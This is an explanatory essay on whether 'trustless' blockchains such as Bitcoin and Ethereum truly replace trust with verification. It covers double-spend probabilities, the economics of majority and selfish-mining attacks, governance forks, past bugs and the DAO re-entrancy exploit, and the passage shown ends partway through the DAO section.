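# "Don't trust, verify": what the record of "trustless" blockchains shows about replacing trust with verification

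## What did "don't trust, verify" promise, and what can a blockchain user check?

Bitcoin is a digital currency that works without a bank or other company keeping its accounts. Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto designed it, and the network started in 2009. Its accounts form a blockchain, which is a public record of every Bitcoin payment. Thousands of computers each hold a copy, and anyone can download the record and check each entry against published rules. Many other cryptocurrencies have since used the same basic design. Ethereum, the best known of them, also runs programs that hold, lend and trade assets.

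Supporters call such systems "trustless", meaning that users don't have to trust any particular party. Researchers have also proposed using cryptographic proofs to check claims about AI systems without taking the developer's word for them. Whether "trustless" is accurate even for Bitcoin depends on what exactly a user can check.

### Digital cash and the bank in the middle

Unlike a banknote, a digital coin is a string of numbers that its owner can copy perfectly and use to pay two different people. Cryptographers call this double spending. A digital signature on the coin does not prevent it, because both copies carry the same genuine signature.

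Before Bitcoin, the standard remedy was a bank. In eCash, a scheme by the cryptographer David Chaum, the bank signed each note without seeing its serial number, so that it could not later trace who had paid whom. But according to Bitcoin Magazine's history of the scheme, before a payment was good, the shopkeeper still had to forward the note to the bank, which looked up the serial number to check that no one had already deposited it. Narayanan and Clark, in ACM Queue (2017), retell the usual story that digital cash failed commercially because it needed this central, bank-like server and no banks wanted to sign on, then correct other parts of that story.

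The computer scientist Nick Szabo argued in *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes* (2001) that a central party of this kind is a weakness in any design. In his view, a designer who writes a "trusted third party" into a protocol assumes a problem is solved, and someone will later have to solve it by the old and expensive means of staff, audits and lawyers. His main example came from his own work on certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites. Verisign, the most popular of them, charged several hundred dollars for a certificate, while the encryption code cost a few dollars at most. Because every secure website needed a certificate from one of these companies, they also decided who could take part.

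Szabo's remedy was more modest than the essay's title. The economy depends on intermediaries such as Visa to connect strangers. Szabo asked designers to estimate the cost of a third party first, and to replace it with mathematics where they could, but predicted that they would more often end up with a simpler third party plus some mathematics. Szabo also thought some security holes were better left open. SSH, a program for logging in to distant computers, leaves open a weakness in the first exchange of keys that websites pay certificate authorities to close, and Szabo knew of no case in which anyone had exploited it against an SSH user. Szabo thought remote attestation, in which hardware reports which program a server is running, could eventually let users check many servers, though they would still have to trust the maker of the hardware.

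In *Bitcoin*, the 2008 design that cryptocurrency users call the white paper, Nakamoto proposed "a system for electronic transactions without relying on trust". Nakamoto argued that banks can reverse payments because they mediate disputes, and that merchants who fear reversals press customers for information and accept some fraud as unavoidable. Nakamoto announced the software in February 2009 in *Bitcoin open source implementation of P2P currency*, which also blamed central banks for debasing their currencies and commercial banks for lending out deposits with barely a fraction in reserve. Users of shared computers had to rely on the system administrator to keep their files private until strong encryption removed that need, and Nakamoto wanted the same for money.

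However, the white paper qualifies this claim on its first page, stating that the system is secure as long as honest participants control more computing power than any group of attackers working together. That condition is hard to reconcile with "without relying on trust" unless "trust" has a narrow meaning.

### The slogan and its two terms

The slogan adapts a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify". President Reagan learned the proverb from Suzanne Massie, a historian of Russia who briefed him from 1984 onwards, according to The World's *Suzanne Massie taught President Ronald Reagan this important Russian phrase* (2014). He then repeated it to Mikhail Gorbachev throughout the nuclear arms talks of 1987. Nobody has found exactly when Bitcoin users changed it to "don't trust, verify". The Bitcoin Annotated's *Don't Trust, Verify*, an online guide to Bitcoin culture, places the new version on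 early forums and on the mailing lists of the cypherpunks, activists who hoped to use cryptography to limit the power of governments and companies. It gives the educator Andreas Antonopoulos most of the credit for spreading the phrase. By 2016 the phrase was on T-shirts for a Bitcoin engineering workshop, according to The Daily Omnivore's *Trust, But Verify* (2018).

In the Bitcoin version of the slogan, verification replaces trust. Arms inspectors only supplemented it, because each government still relied on the other for whatever the inspectors could not see.

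Trust here means relying on a person or organisation whose conduct one cannot check or compel, and so being open to betrayal. Verification means establishing that a claim is true by a check one can run oneself, without relying on whoever makes the claim. A customer who reads a balance on a bank statement trusts the bank and, if an auditor has examined the bank's books, the auditor as well. A Bitcoin user with the right software can recompute a balance from the first payment onwards. People blur this distinction when they say they trust a bulletproof vest because somebody has tested it well. Szabo therefore recommended reading "trusts" as "is vulnerable to" wherever a security engineer writes it, a substitution that Alan Karp, Mark Miller and others had suggested.

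By that test no system is trustless, as Szabo has said repeatedly. In *Money, Blockchains, and Social Scalability* (2017), Szabo prefers "trust minimization", which means reducing people's vulnerability to one another and to intermediaries. Encryption, for example, keeps eavesdroppers out of an email, but the recipient can still forward it. Szabo repeated the point in a November 2025 post quoted by Bitcoinist, calling real cryptocurrencies "trust-minimized" and pointing to their exposure to the law. The word "trustless" is still in use, however. Blockworks' *Ethereum’s ‘Trustless Manifesto’ and the return to first principles* reports on a manifesto that asks Ethereum developers to build with no critical secrets, no indispensable intermediaries and no unverifiable outcomes. Those are demands on future designs, and the manifesto says existing ones rely on a shrinking circle of intermediaries.

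### What a blockchain consists of

Most of a blockchain's parts are older than Bitcoin. The basic tool is the hash function, a procedure that turns a file of almost any size into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to the file, or to find two files that share a hash. Yaga, Mell and colleagues (2018) calculate in *Blockchain Technology Overview*, a primer from the US standards institute NIST, that the entire Bitcoin network, at its 2015 speed, would need about 36 trillion years to find two files with the same hash under the function Bitcoin uses.

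Bitcoin uses digital signatures to establish who may spend a coin. Each user has a private key, which is a secret number, and a public key that software computes from it. The user signs a message with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the key and the message, but the public key alone is not enough to produce a signature. Bitcoin has no other form of identity. Coins belong to public keys or to shorter addresses derived from them.

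A block is a batch of transactions with a short header. To summarize the batch in the header, software hashes each transaction, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one remains. This is a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, and the last hash is its root. In a block of 1,024 transactions, ten hashes are enough to prove that a particular transaction is included. The header also contains the hash of the previous block's header, which links the blocks into a chain. If somebody alters a payment from three years ago, the root of that block changes, so its header's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next block. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta worked out nearly all of this structure in the 1990s as a way to date documents. Narayanan and Clark describe two companies that sold such a service and printed a hash in a newspaper advertisement so that later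 changes to the record could be detected.

A chain of hashes reveals tampering, but it cannot settle which of two well-formed chains is the real one. A vote among computers can't settle it either, because one person can pose as many voters. Nakamoto's solution was proof of work, which Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor had proposed in 1992 to deter spam. Anyone who wants to add a block (a miner) must use trial and error to find a number that, when placed in the block's header, makes the header's hash fall below a target. In an example from Yaga and colleagues, an old computer needed 10,730,896 guesses and 54 seconds to find a number that made the hash begin with six zeros. Requiring one more zero makes the puzzle sixteen times harder on average, though their run was unlucky and took 934 million guesses and 78 minutes. Checking either answer takes a single hash. Bitcoin's software adjusts the target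 every 2,016 blocks so that a new block appears about every ten minutes, and a successful miner collects newly created coins.

Other blockchains, including Ethereum since 2022, use proof of stake to choose who writes the next block. Participants lock up coins as a deposit, and in the simplest version someone with 42% of the locked coins writes 42% of the blocks. Either way, participants need money to gain influence and can't get it by creating extra identities, which are free.

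A full node is a computer that holds the blockchain and checks every transaction and block against the rules itself, whether or not its owner mines. A light client keeps only the block headers, which for Bitcoin take up about 4.2 megabytes a year. It can confirm that a payment is in a block on the chain with the most work, but not that the payment was valid, so its user relies on miners to have checked that.

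Ethereum and similar blockchains also store smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move assets according to their code. A user triggers a contract by sending it a transaction. Every node that runs the program must get the same result, which becomes part of the record. A contract cannot fetch outside information, such as a web page, because different nodes might then get different results, so someone has to send that information in.

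### One payment, from signature to confirmation

Suppose Alice once received 0.5 bitcoin and wants to pay Bob 0.3. Her wallet software writes a transaction that lists the earlier payment as its source and has two outputs: 0.3 to Bob's address and 0.1999 to one of her own as change. The remaining 0.0001 is a fee for the miner. She signs the transaction with her private key, and her software sends it to a few nodes, which check it and pass it on without Bob having to do anything.

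The payment now waits with others that no block yet contains. A miner gathers a batch of them, adds a transaction that pays out the mining reward, computes the Merkle root, and starts guessing. Some miner eventually finds a number that works and broadcasts the block. If Bob runs a full node, it then checks the following for itself:

- Each signature fits the public key that owns the coins.
- No earlier transaction on the chain has spent those coins, and no payment hands out more than it takes in.
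- The miner has claimed no more than the scheduled reward plus the fees. The reward began at 50 bitcoins per block and halves about every four years (it has been 3.125 since 2024), which caps the total supply at about 21 million.
- The header's hash falls below the target, and the block links to the one before it.

Bob's computer rejects any block that fails one of these tests, no matter how much computing power is behind it. For these tests the slogan is literally true, because Bob doesn't have to trust Alice, the miner, or the stranger whose computer sent him the block.

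Bob cannot check in the same way whether the block will stay in the chain. Two miners sometimes find valid blocks at nearly the same moment, and for a while different nodes hold different versions of the latest history. Nodes resolve the tie by following whichever branch comes to contain more work, which is usually the longer one. Payments in the abandoned block go back to waiting for a new block unless the winning branch already includes them. So one block containing Alice's payment is weak evidence that the payment to Bob is permanent. Each later block on top of it, which users call a confirmation, strengthens the evidence, and the white paper calculates by how much.

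### How long Bob should wait

Suppose Alice is paying Bob for a car and wants to cheat him. She secretly builds a rival to the public chain, in which the same coins return to her. If her chain overtakes the public one, every node switches to it and Bob's payment disappears. Bob therefore has to decide how many blocks to wait for, after the one with his payment, before he hands over the car.

Let *q* be Alice's share of all mining power and *p* = 1 − *q* everyone else's share, so that she finds each new block with probability *q*. Let *r* be the chance that she ever makes up a deficit of one block. With probability *q*, she finds the next block and draws level. With probability *p*, someone else finds it and she is two blocks behind, and her chance of making up both is *r*². So *r* = *q* + *pr*², which has two solutions, 1 and *q/p*. If she holds less than half of the mining power, *r* = *q/p*,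 and her chance of catching up from *z* blocks behind is (*q/p*)^*z*. If she holds half or more, she is certain to catch up eventually.

Bob does not know how many blocks Alice has already found in secret. While the others produce *z* blocks, she finds λ = *zq/p* on average, and Nakamoto models the actual number *k* with a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of independent random events. Having found *k*, she has *z* − *k* still to make up; if *k* is larger than *z*, she has already won. Adding up all the cases and rearranging gives the probability that the fraud succeeds:

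P = 1 − Σ(k=0..z) (λ^k e^(−λ) / k!) × (1 − (q/p)^(z−k))

If *q* = 0.1 and *z* = 5, then λ is about 0.56 and *q/p* is one ninth. Alice has a 57% chance of having found no blocks by the time Bob has his five extra blocks, and in that case her chance of ever catching up is one in 59,049. Most of the risk comes from cases in which she has found at least one block, but her total chance of catching up is still only 0.0009, or about one in 1,100.

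With *q* = 0.3 and the same five blocks, she has found 2.1 blocks on average, *q/p* is three sevenths, and the total comes to 0.18. Tripling her share of the power has multiplied Bob's risk by nearly 200. He can bring it down again by waiting, but the wait grows quickly as her share approaches one half:

| Attacker's share of computing power | Further blocks needed for a risk below 0.1% | Approximate wait at ten minutes a block |
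|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 50 minutes |
| 20% | 11 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 30% | 24 | 4 hours |
| 40% | 89 | 15 hours |
| 45% | 340 | 2 days 9 hours |

The calculation depends on *q*, which Bob has to supply himself. The headers prove that somebody did the work, but Bob can't tell from them who did it, or whether several large miners are secretly acting together, in which case their shares add up. If *q* is one half, the formula gives him no protection however long he waits. The condition on the white paper's first page is therefore an assumption about how miners behave, and Bob's node can't test it.

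The checks that Bob's node can run limit what a successful attacker can do. Alice can take back her own recent payment. Yaga and colleagues point out that, with enough computing power, she can also leave other people's transactions out of the record. But she cannot create coins from nothing or spend coins whose keys she lacks, because full nodes would reject the block. A light client has less protection, because an attacker who overpowers the network can show it invented transactions for as long as the attack lasts.

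### What the check leaves out

A full node checks each block against the rules in its own software, but it cannot check whether those rules are good. It can confirm that no miner has exceeded the supply schedule. Whether a currency capped at 21 million coins makes good money, and who may change the cap, are economic and political questions. This limit matters for Nakamoto's complaint about central banks, which was largely about policy. Users can verify that a policy is in force, but somebody still chose it. Similarly, every node executes a smart contract's code as written, including any mistakes.

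Nodes also can't check facts from outside the blockchain. If Bob's buyer pays for the car in bitcoin, every node can confirm the payment, but not that the car arrived. Similarly, a contract that insures farmers against drought needs a rainfall figure from an outside source, such as a weather service. The nodes will agree on which figure the service sent, but they can't tell whether a broken sensor or a bribed official made it false.

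A valid signature proves that somebody used the right private key, but not that the owner used it or meant to pay. A thief who copies Alice's key can sign a transaction that passes every node's checks, and ordinarily nobody can reverse it afterwards. If she loses the key, her coins stay visible on the record but no one can move them. Yaga and colleagues note that when the news reports a theft of cryptocurrency, the cause is almost always a stolen key rather than a breach of the blockchain. Many users guard against theft and loss by leaving their keys with a company, but a full node cannot check what that company does with them.

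## Does the shared record hold without trust in those who maintain it?

Bitcoin's record is secure only while attackers hold less than half of all mining power, a condition that computer scientists call the honest-majority assumption. "Honest" here means only that a miner builds on the chain with the most work and publishes each new block at once, whatever the motive.

Nobody can prove mathematically that attackers will hold less than half of the mining power, because that depends on what people find worth doing. Nakamoto argued in the white paper that someone with more than half should earn more by collecting mining rewards than by cheating people and ruining the value of their own coins. Whether that is true depends on how much mining pays and how much there is to steal.

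Researchers had used thresholds of this kind since the 1980s to work out how many computers in a network could fail or send false messages before the rest could no longer agree. A company that runs its own servers can treat such a threshold as a safety margin because it decides who gets a server. Anyone can connect machines to Bitcoin anonymously, so someone willing to pay enough could gain a majority. The economist Eric Budish (2024) argues in *Trust at Scale* that Nakamoto erred by adopting the old threshold without asking how much a majority would cost. The argument first circulated in 2018, and the Quarterly Journal of Economics published it in 2025.

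### What a majority costs

Budish starts from free entry. Let *N* be the honest miners' total computing power, *c* the cost of running one unit of it for the ten minutes a block takes, and *p* the reward for a block. If miners together spend less than *p*, mining is profitable and newcomers plug in more machines. The extra machines don't produce more blocks, because the software raises the difficulty, so they only divide the same reward more thinly. If miners spend more than *p*, some of them switch off. Spending therefore settles near the reward:

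N × c = p

Miners shut machines down or gave their electricity to AI data centres as Bitcoin's price fell in 2026. By late July, the mining difficulty was about a fifth below its November 2025 peak, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026).

An attacker from outside has to bring more power than all the honest miners have. Call it *A* × *N*, where *A* is greater than 1, and suppose the attack lasts as long as *t* ordinary blocks. If *V* is what the attacker stands to gain, the attack is unprofitable only when

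A × t × N × c > V

Since *N* × *c* equals *p*, the two conditions combine into one:

p > V / (A × t)

The reward for each block must exceed a fixed fraction of the largest prize on offer, so if the prize grows a thousandfold, the minimum reward must too.

To find the fraction, Budish assumes that recipients wait an hour before handing anything over and that the attacker spreads the fraudulent payments over another hour. An attacker with 51% of the power gains on the public chain so slowly that the attack takes nine and a half hours on average. The attack is cheapest with about 59%, which makes *A* 1.43 and *t* about 14 blocks. Their product is 20, so the reward must be at least 5% of the prize.

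Bitcoin's reward is 3.125 coins a block, and miners find about 144 blocks a day. On 4 December 2026 the price was falling towards $50,000, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin slides towards US$50,000* (2026). At $50,000 a coin, miners receive $156,250 a block, $22.5 million a day and $8.2 billion a year, excluding transaction fees. By this calculation, any theft of more than $3.1 million, which is twenty times the block reward, would be profitable.

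| Largest gain from an attack | Reward needed per block | Reward needed per year | Multiple of the December 2026 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.1 million | $156,250 | $8.2 billion | 1 |
| $1 billion | $50 million | $2.6 trillion | 320 |
| $40 billion | $2 billion | $105 trillion | 12,800 |

The figure in the last row is roughly the world's economic output in 2023. Longer waits deter larger thefts. If waiting and spending together took a week instead of two hours, the December reward would deter thefts of up to about $170 million, but few people want to wait days for a payment to settle.

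Even these figures may overstate the strength of the defence, because an attacker whose chain wins collects the rewards on it. Budish proves that the net cost of an attack is zero if the attacker's machines are as efficient as everyone else's, the difficulty doesn't change during the attack, and the coin's price doesn't fall. He considers that case unrealistic and uses it as a benchmark.

Banks can spend far less on security. A branch needs only a few guards because robbers know that the police will come and that a court may jail them, and one police force can protect thousands of branches. A proof-of-work chain relies on its miners alone for protection, and it pays all of them every ten minutes. Budish puts the cost of trust in American finance at no more than 0.1% of the money moved. If a thief could double-spend an hour's worth of ordinary payments and recipients waited an hour, a blockchain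 would have to pay its miners 30% of everything its users sent. If recipients waited a day, it would have to pay 3.3%.

### Why nobody has attacked Bitcoin this way

All the bitcoins in existence are worth about $1 trillion, and by this calculation a $3 million operation could threaten the record of who owns them. Yet nobody is known to have reversed settled Bitcoin payments with a majority of the mining power. Budish argues only that the costs of such a system would become absurd if it became important to the world economy and had no help from the law. *More (or Less) Economic Limits of the Blockchain* (2019) quotes the abstract of the 2018 version, which said more bluntly that Bitcoin "would be majority attacked if it became sufficiently economically important". The usual explanation for Bitcoin's safety so far is its hardware.

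Since 2013 miners have used chips that only compute Bitcoin's hash function. In late July 2026 the network made about 868 billion billion guesses a second. One Bitmain S21 XP makes 270 trillion and draws 3,645 watts, according to *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026). An outsider would need 3.2 million of these machines just to match the honest miners, and nearly 12 gigawatts to run them, about the output of a dozen large nuclear reactors. Nobody is going to rent that much capacity for a few hours. The equations leave out this obstacle. It is probably the best reason to doubt that anyone could mount the attack for $3 million today, though it does not stop an insider who already runs the machines.

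However, an insider's machines would become worthless if the attack destroyed confidence in Bitcoin. Budish accepts this point and recalculates, assuming the attacker would lose the purchase value of the machines as well as a few hours' running costs. This makes the same block reward about 2,500 times more effective as a deterrent. By this method, the world's Bitcoin machines are worth $12.5 billion at a reward of $250,000 a block, and roughly $8 billion at the December 2026 reward. A potential loss of that size may be enough to explain why Bitcoin has survived.

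This protection works only if the price collapses after an attack; otherwise the machines keep their value and the attacker loses little. But in a collapse honest holders also lose their savings, and anyone who has bet on a fall profits. A hostile government might attack even without the prospect of profit. For a saboteur who wants money, the size of the futures market gives some idea of the possible gain. Budish found about $9 billion of Bitcoin futures outstanding on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange in April 2024 and about $24 billion on cryptocurrency exchanges.

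The fear of losing their machines' value also restrains small miners less than it seems to. Suppose a miner owns machines worth $1 million, and a successful attack would make them worthless. If helping the attack raises its chance of success by only 0.01 percentage points, the miner's expected loss from helping is $100, and any larger bribe is worth taking. A miner who refuses still loses the machines' value if the attack succeeds anyway. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) argues more generally that a briber has to pay each miner only for the difference that miner makes, so spreading mining among many small owners can lower the cost of bribing them. The argument assumes that the briber can reach thousands of strangers and check that they deliver, which would be hard to do in secret.

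Low prices also weaken the deterrent. By Belov's figures for 6 December 2026, an S21 XP earned about 77 cents a day after electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour, while an older Bitmain model lost about a dollar. An owner whose machines are already worth little more than scrap has little to lose if an attack makes them useless. The problem may grow as scheduled halvings cut the number of new coins per block. Unless the price or the fees rise enough to compensate, miners will spend less and a majority of mining power will cost less.

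### Can users punish an attacker?

Defenders of cryptocurrencies also expect users to respond to an attack. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's founder, considered this possibility in a 2016 post that Budish quotes. After a first attack, Bitcoin's users could change the mining puzzle to make the attacker's chips useless, but this would make the honest miners' chips useless too. Miners would then have to use general-purpose computers, and the attacker could use those to attack again and again.

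Ethereum's software punishes cheating more precisely. A block becomes final only when holders of at least two thirds of the locked coins have signed it. If two conflicting blocks both become final, holders of at least a third of the locked coins must have signed both, and their signatures prove that they cheated. The software then destroys the cheaters' deposits, which Ethereum users call slashing. Honest participants keep their deposits, and the coin's price need not collapse for the cheaters to be punished.

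Budish counts this as a real improvement over Bitcoin, but he and other researchers have proved that it has limits. An attacker who holds two thirds or more of the locked coins can delay the punishment long enough to withdraw them. Against a smaller attacker, slashing is certain to work only if messages cross the network within a known time. Anyone with more than a third of the locked coins can hold up final settlement by staying silent. Silence looks the same as a broken internet connection, so the software penalises it slowly. Budish calculates that stopping Ethereum for a day would cost 0.09% of the honest participants' total stake, and stopping it for a week would cost 4.68%.

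According to Ethereum's documentation, the defence against attackers too large to slash is the "social layer", meaning that users agree among themselves to abandon the attacker's chain for another. Budish expects courts to get involved if large sums are in dispute. Courts may already deter attacks on Bitcoin, since someone who attacked it after betting against it on a regulated exchange would risk prison. It is hard to tell how much of Bitcoin's safety comes from this, because deterred attacks leave no evidence.

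### Attacks on smaller chains

The model fits smaller currencies better. Ethereum Classic, which split from Ethereum in 2016, suffered a majority attack in January 2019 and three more in August 2020. Its miners used graphics cards rather than specialised machines, as did the miners of the much larger Ethereum at the time, so an attacker could rent enough computing power for a few hours and then return it.

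The attackers replaced between 140 and 7,000 blocks, or about half an hour to a day of history, according to Budish's list. The exchange Coinbase counted about $1.1 million of double spending in the 2019 attack. The analytics firm Bitquery estimated that the first attack of August 2020 took $5.6 million using about $192,000 of rented computing power. Both are estimates from the public record, and Budish warns that reports of these attacks are thin. Still, the equations predict a return of that size for a chain with small rewards and machines for hire. Ethereum Classic kept trading afterwards, so a majority attack does not always cause the collapse that is supposed to punish the attacker.

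The best-documented recent case is less clear. In August 2025 Qubic, a blockchain project that directs its participants' computers to outside tasks, used those computers to mine Monero, a currency designed to hide who pays whom. Qubic announced a "51% takeover", and several news outlets repeated the claim. Outsiders could not easily check it because Monero's blocks do not show who mined them.

In *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, Lee and Kim (2025) reconstructed the campaign from Monero nodes, Qubic's instructions to its miners, and data Monero volunteers had collected. They confirmed the results with keys Qubic released after each week's mining. They attributed 13,782 of 58,944 blocks (23.4%) to Qubic. Its share came close to 50% or briefly passed it in a few separate hours, but never reached 51% over a whole day or week.

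Even those peak hours are weak evidence of a majority. Monero produces a block about every two minutes, or about 30 an hour, so a miner with a steady 35% of the power would find at least half of them in about one hour out of fifteen by luck. Lee and Kim may have missed some blocks that never spread far through the network, but the 93 such blocks the volunteers supplied barely changed the totals. Qubic's claim holds only if "51%" means a passing peak, but an attacker needs a lasting majority to be sure of rewriting the record.

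Qubic disrupted Monero with less than half of the network's mining power by using selfish mining. In this tactic, a miner keeps a new block secret and works on the next while the others keep working on a competing block. When the others begin to catch up, the miner publishes the hidden branch. If it is longer, nodes switch to it and discard the others' blocks, wasting the work spent on them. During the campaign, discarded branches became more common on Monero and also longer.

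Selfish mining pays only above a certain share of mining power, which is one third if other miners always side against the selfish miner when two branches tie. Lee and Kim found that Qubic received almost no help in ties and held about 28% of the power during its active periods. It ended up with 11,045 blocks, 4% fewer than the 11,505 it should have earned by mining honestly. Its total includes blocks that were easier to mine because Monero's difficulty fell after each active period.

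Volunteers countered Qubic by reading the messages on its network, rebuilding its hidden blocks and publishing them before Qubic did. Qubic responded with encryption, and then left transactions out of the data it shared so that nobody could rebuild a block in time. Lee and Kim could not establish whether the volunteers' efforts harmed Qubic.

Qubic may have wanted publicity more than mining income. It said that it sold the Monero it mined to buy back and destroy its own tokens, and the announcement brought it attention. The attention did little for the token, which lost 43% between 1 August and 17 October while Monero lost 1%. But a miner who wants attention may accept a loss, so making attacks unprofitable does less to deter such a miner.

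### Who controls the mining power

Bitcoin's miners can't hide their size quite as well, because most of them work through pools. At the July 2026 level of competition, the owner of one S21 XP would find a block about once in 61 years. To get a steady income, owners join a pool, which combines their guesses and divides the rewards. By 28 November, independent miners had found only 41 blocks in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Independent Bitcoin Miners Find 41 Blocks So Far in 2026* (2026), while the whole network had produced around 48,000.

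A small group of mining pools, including Foundry USA, AntPool and F2Pool, often coordinates more than half of Bitcoin's mining power, according to Basis Desk's *Mining Pool Centralization* (2026), an explainer that its publisher labels as AI-generated. The group may be getting smaller. The exchange Binance decided to close its pool in November 2026, and Brooks (2026), in *Binance Pool Exit Sharpens Bitcoin Mining Concentration Concerns*, expected its miners to move to larger pools.

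Pool members own the machines, so three companies do not necessarily own half of them. A pool's operator chooses which transactions go into a block and which earlier block it builds on, then sends the puzzle to the members, who can switch their machines to another pool within minutes. A few operators acting together could therefore start an attack with the members' machines, but could continue it only while the members stayed. Members can notice an attack because their instructions identify the block they are extending. Lee and Kim monitored Qubic by collecting the same kind of instructions every five seconds.

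Pool shares can also make ownership look more dispersed than it is, since one company can spread its machines over several pools. They therefore give Bob only a rough idea of any attacker's share when he decides how long to wait for his payment. He has to rely on the pool operators not to collude, and on the machine owners to leave the pools if the operators do.

Very few companies make the mining machines. A 2025 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that Bitmain had made about four fifths of them. A machine's owner decides where to direct its computing power, but relies on software that Bitmain installed, which could in principle shut the machine down or redirect it.

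On Ethereum, control of one third of the locked coins is enough to stop the network from settling payments. Lido, a service that locks up coins for many customers, came close to that share in 2023 but had fallen to about a quarter by 2025. As with mining pools, its share overstates what any one party controls, because Lido divides the coins among many separate operators, who run the computers and sign the blocks. Together, these operators could stop settlement only if their combined share rose above a third or other large holders joined them.

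## Who decides what the rules are?

A full node enforces the rules in its software, which people write. Mining settles the order of payments, but not which version of the software everyone should run. Lo, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Distributed Trust Through the Lens of Software Architecture* that blockchains need a layer of coordination above the consensus algorithm, where people decide which code to use and who may change it.

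### From proposal to rule

Most Bitcoin nodes run Bitcoin Core, the direct descendant of Nakamoto's own program. Someone who wants a new rule usually raises it on a public mailing list and writes it up as a Bitcoin Improvement Proposal, or BIP. Anyone may submit or criticise code for it, but only a handful of maintainers can merge that code into Core. After they publish a release, miners have to install it and mark their blocks to signal that they are ready. Once enough blocks in a 2,016-block period carry the mark, nodes running the release start to enforce the rule. If the chain splits over the rule, exchanges choose which branch to list as "bitcoin".

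Ethereum works in a similar way, except that several independent teams write node software and agree in open calls on a date for each change. Bitcoin Core does not update itself because, according to a statement signed by 31 contributors, nobody should be able to push a change onto users who have not chosen to install it (Bitcoin Core, 2025).

A user who installs nothing can still end up accepting a rule change, depending on its type. Suppose the block size limit is one megabyte. If miners and upgraded nodes lower it to half a megabyte, old nodes still accept every new block, because smaller blocks also satisfy the old rule. Developers call this a soft fork. If they instead raise the limit to two megabytes, old nodes reject the first block over one megabyte and everything built on it. This is a hard fork, and it splits the chain unless everyone upgrades or nobody mines the old branch.

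An old node accepts a soft fork that most miners support, without checking the new rule or even detecting it. It automatically rejects a hard fork. Anyone who wants to resist a soft fork therefore has to organise a split, while the supporters of a hard fork have to persuade everyone else to upgrade.

### Three emergencies

On 15 August 2010 someone exploited an arithmetic bug in Bitcoin to turn half a bitcoin into payments of 92 billion bitcoins to each of two addresses. When nodes added the two amounts, the total exceeded the largest number the program could store and wrapped around to slightly less than zero, so the transaction passed the check that it paid out no more than it took in. Nakamoto released a corrected version within about five hours and asked miners to abandon the chain that contained the transaction. By the next day the corrected chain had more work behind it, and the 184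 billion coins disappeared from the record. Hardly anyone objected, since a bitcoin cost less than ten cents and the only alternative was a currency with almost 9,000 times the promised supply.

On 11 March 2013 a miner produced a block that drew on more earlier payments than any before it. Nodes running the newest version, 0.8, accepted the block, while many older ones rejected it. Andresen (2013), in *March 2013 Chain Fork Post-Mortem*, traced the split to a limit on how many records the older versions' database could lock at once. The limit had become a rule about which blocks were valid, though nobody had written that rule or knew it existed. Two computers running the same old version could get different results for the same block, because the number of locks needed depended on how each computer had arranged its files.

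About 60% of the mining power was extending the 0.8 chain, so the old chain would not catch up on its own. Older nodes could never accept the large block, but newer nodes accepted both chains as valid and would switch to whichever had more work. The quickest fix was therefore to make the old chain longer. The operators of two large pools, BTCGuild and Slush, went back to version 0.7 and gave up what Andresen calls significant amounts of money. Exchanges and the payment company BitPay suspended deposits. At least one large double spend succeeded; the person who carried it out wanted to see whether it was possible.

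A few developers and pool operators had thus reversed several hours of valid history, which is also what a majority attacker does. They had good reasons, and Princeton CITP's *Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork* credits "centralized decision-making" in its title with having "saved the day". The blog post attributes the small amount of damage to the developers' competence, which means users were relying on that competence that night.

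In September 2018 the developers withheld part of the truth about a bug for three days. According to Bitcoin Magazine, a performance improvement released in March 2017 had led nodes to skip checking whether a single transaction spent the same coin twice. In version 0.14, such a transaction crashed the node. After a redesign in version 0.15, a miner could use one to create money, and nodes would have accepted the result. So for about a year, users were mistaken if they believed their own nodes were enforcing the cap of 21 million coins.

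Bitcoin Core's *Full disclosure* (2018) gives the timeline. An anonymous report on 17 September described only the crash. Less than three hours later, the developer Matt Corallo found the inflation bug. That evening he gave the fix to a large mining pool, and the developers then published it. Both times they mentioned only the crash, because they wanted miners and businesses to upgrade before anyone learned how to create coins. Another developer, Greg Maxwell, had timestamped the hash of a test that demonstrated the inflation bug, so that people could later confirm when the developers had known about it.

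On 20 September David Jaenson independently found the inflation bug and a public forum post described it, so the developers released the full account. They believed more than half of the mining power had upgraded by then. The secrecy probably helped. Bitcoin Optech's *CVE-2018-17144* records that nobody exploited the bug on the main network, but that after the disclosure someone exploited it on Bitcoin's test network, where outdated nodes accepted the double spend.

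### The DAO

Nobody defended the 184 billion coins of 2010. In 2016 Ethereum's developers faced a theft that many users thought they should leave alone.

The DAO was an investment fund that ran on Ethereum as a smart contract. Members bought its tokens with ether, Ethereum's currency, and voted on which projects to finance, with no manager to pay. It raised about 12 million ether in its token sale in April and May 2016. This was around a seventh of all ether at the time and was worth some $150 million. Several prominent Ethereum developers, including Buterin, had agreed to serve as its "curators", who approved the addresses that could receive money.

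A member who disagreed with the others could leave and take a share of the ether into a new fund. The code for leaving paid the member first and updated the fund's accounts afterwards. On Ethereum the recipient of a payment can itself be a program, which runs as soon as the money arrives, and an attacker wrote one that immediately asked to be paid again. Programmers call this flaw re-entrancy. In a simplified version, the fund holds 1,000 ether, of which 10 belong to the attacker:

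| Step | Attacker's balance in the fund's accounts | Ether left in the fund |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker asks to withdraw; the fund finds a balance of 10 and pays 10 | 10 | 990 |
| The payment triggers the attacker's program, which asks again; the fund still finds 10 and pays 10 | 10 | 980 |
| The same happens once more | 10 | 970 |
| The attacker's program stops asking; the fund finishes all three withdrawals and sets the balance to zero | 0 | 970 |

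The attacker has withdrawn 30 ether after depositing 10. Setting the balance to zero before paying would have prevented this, because there would have been nothing left to withdraw at the second request.

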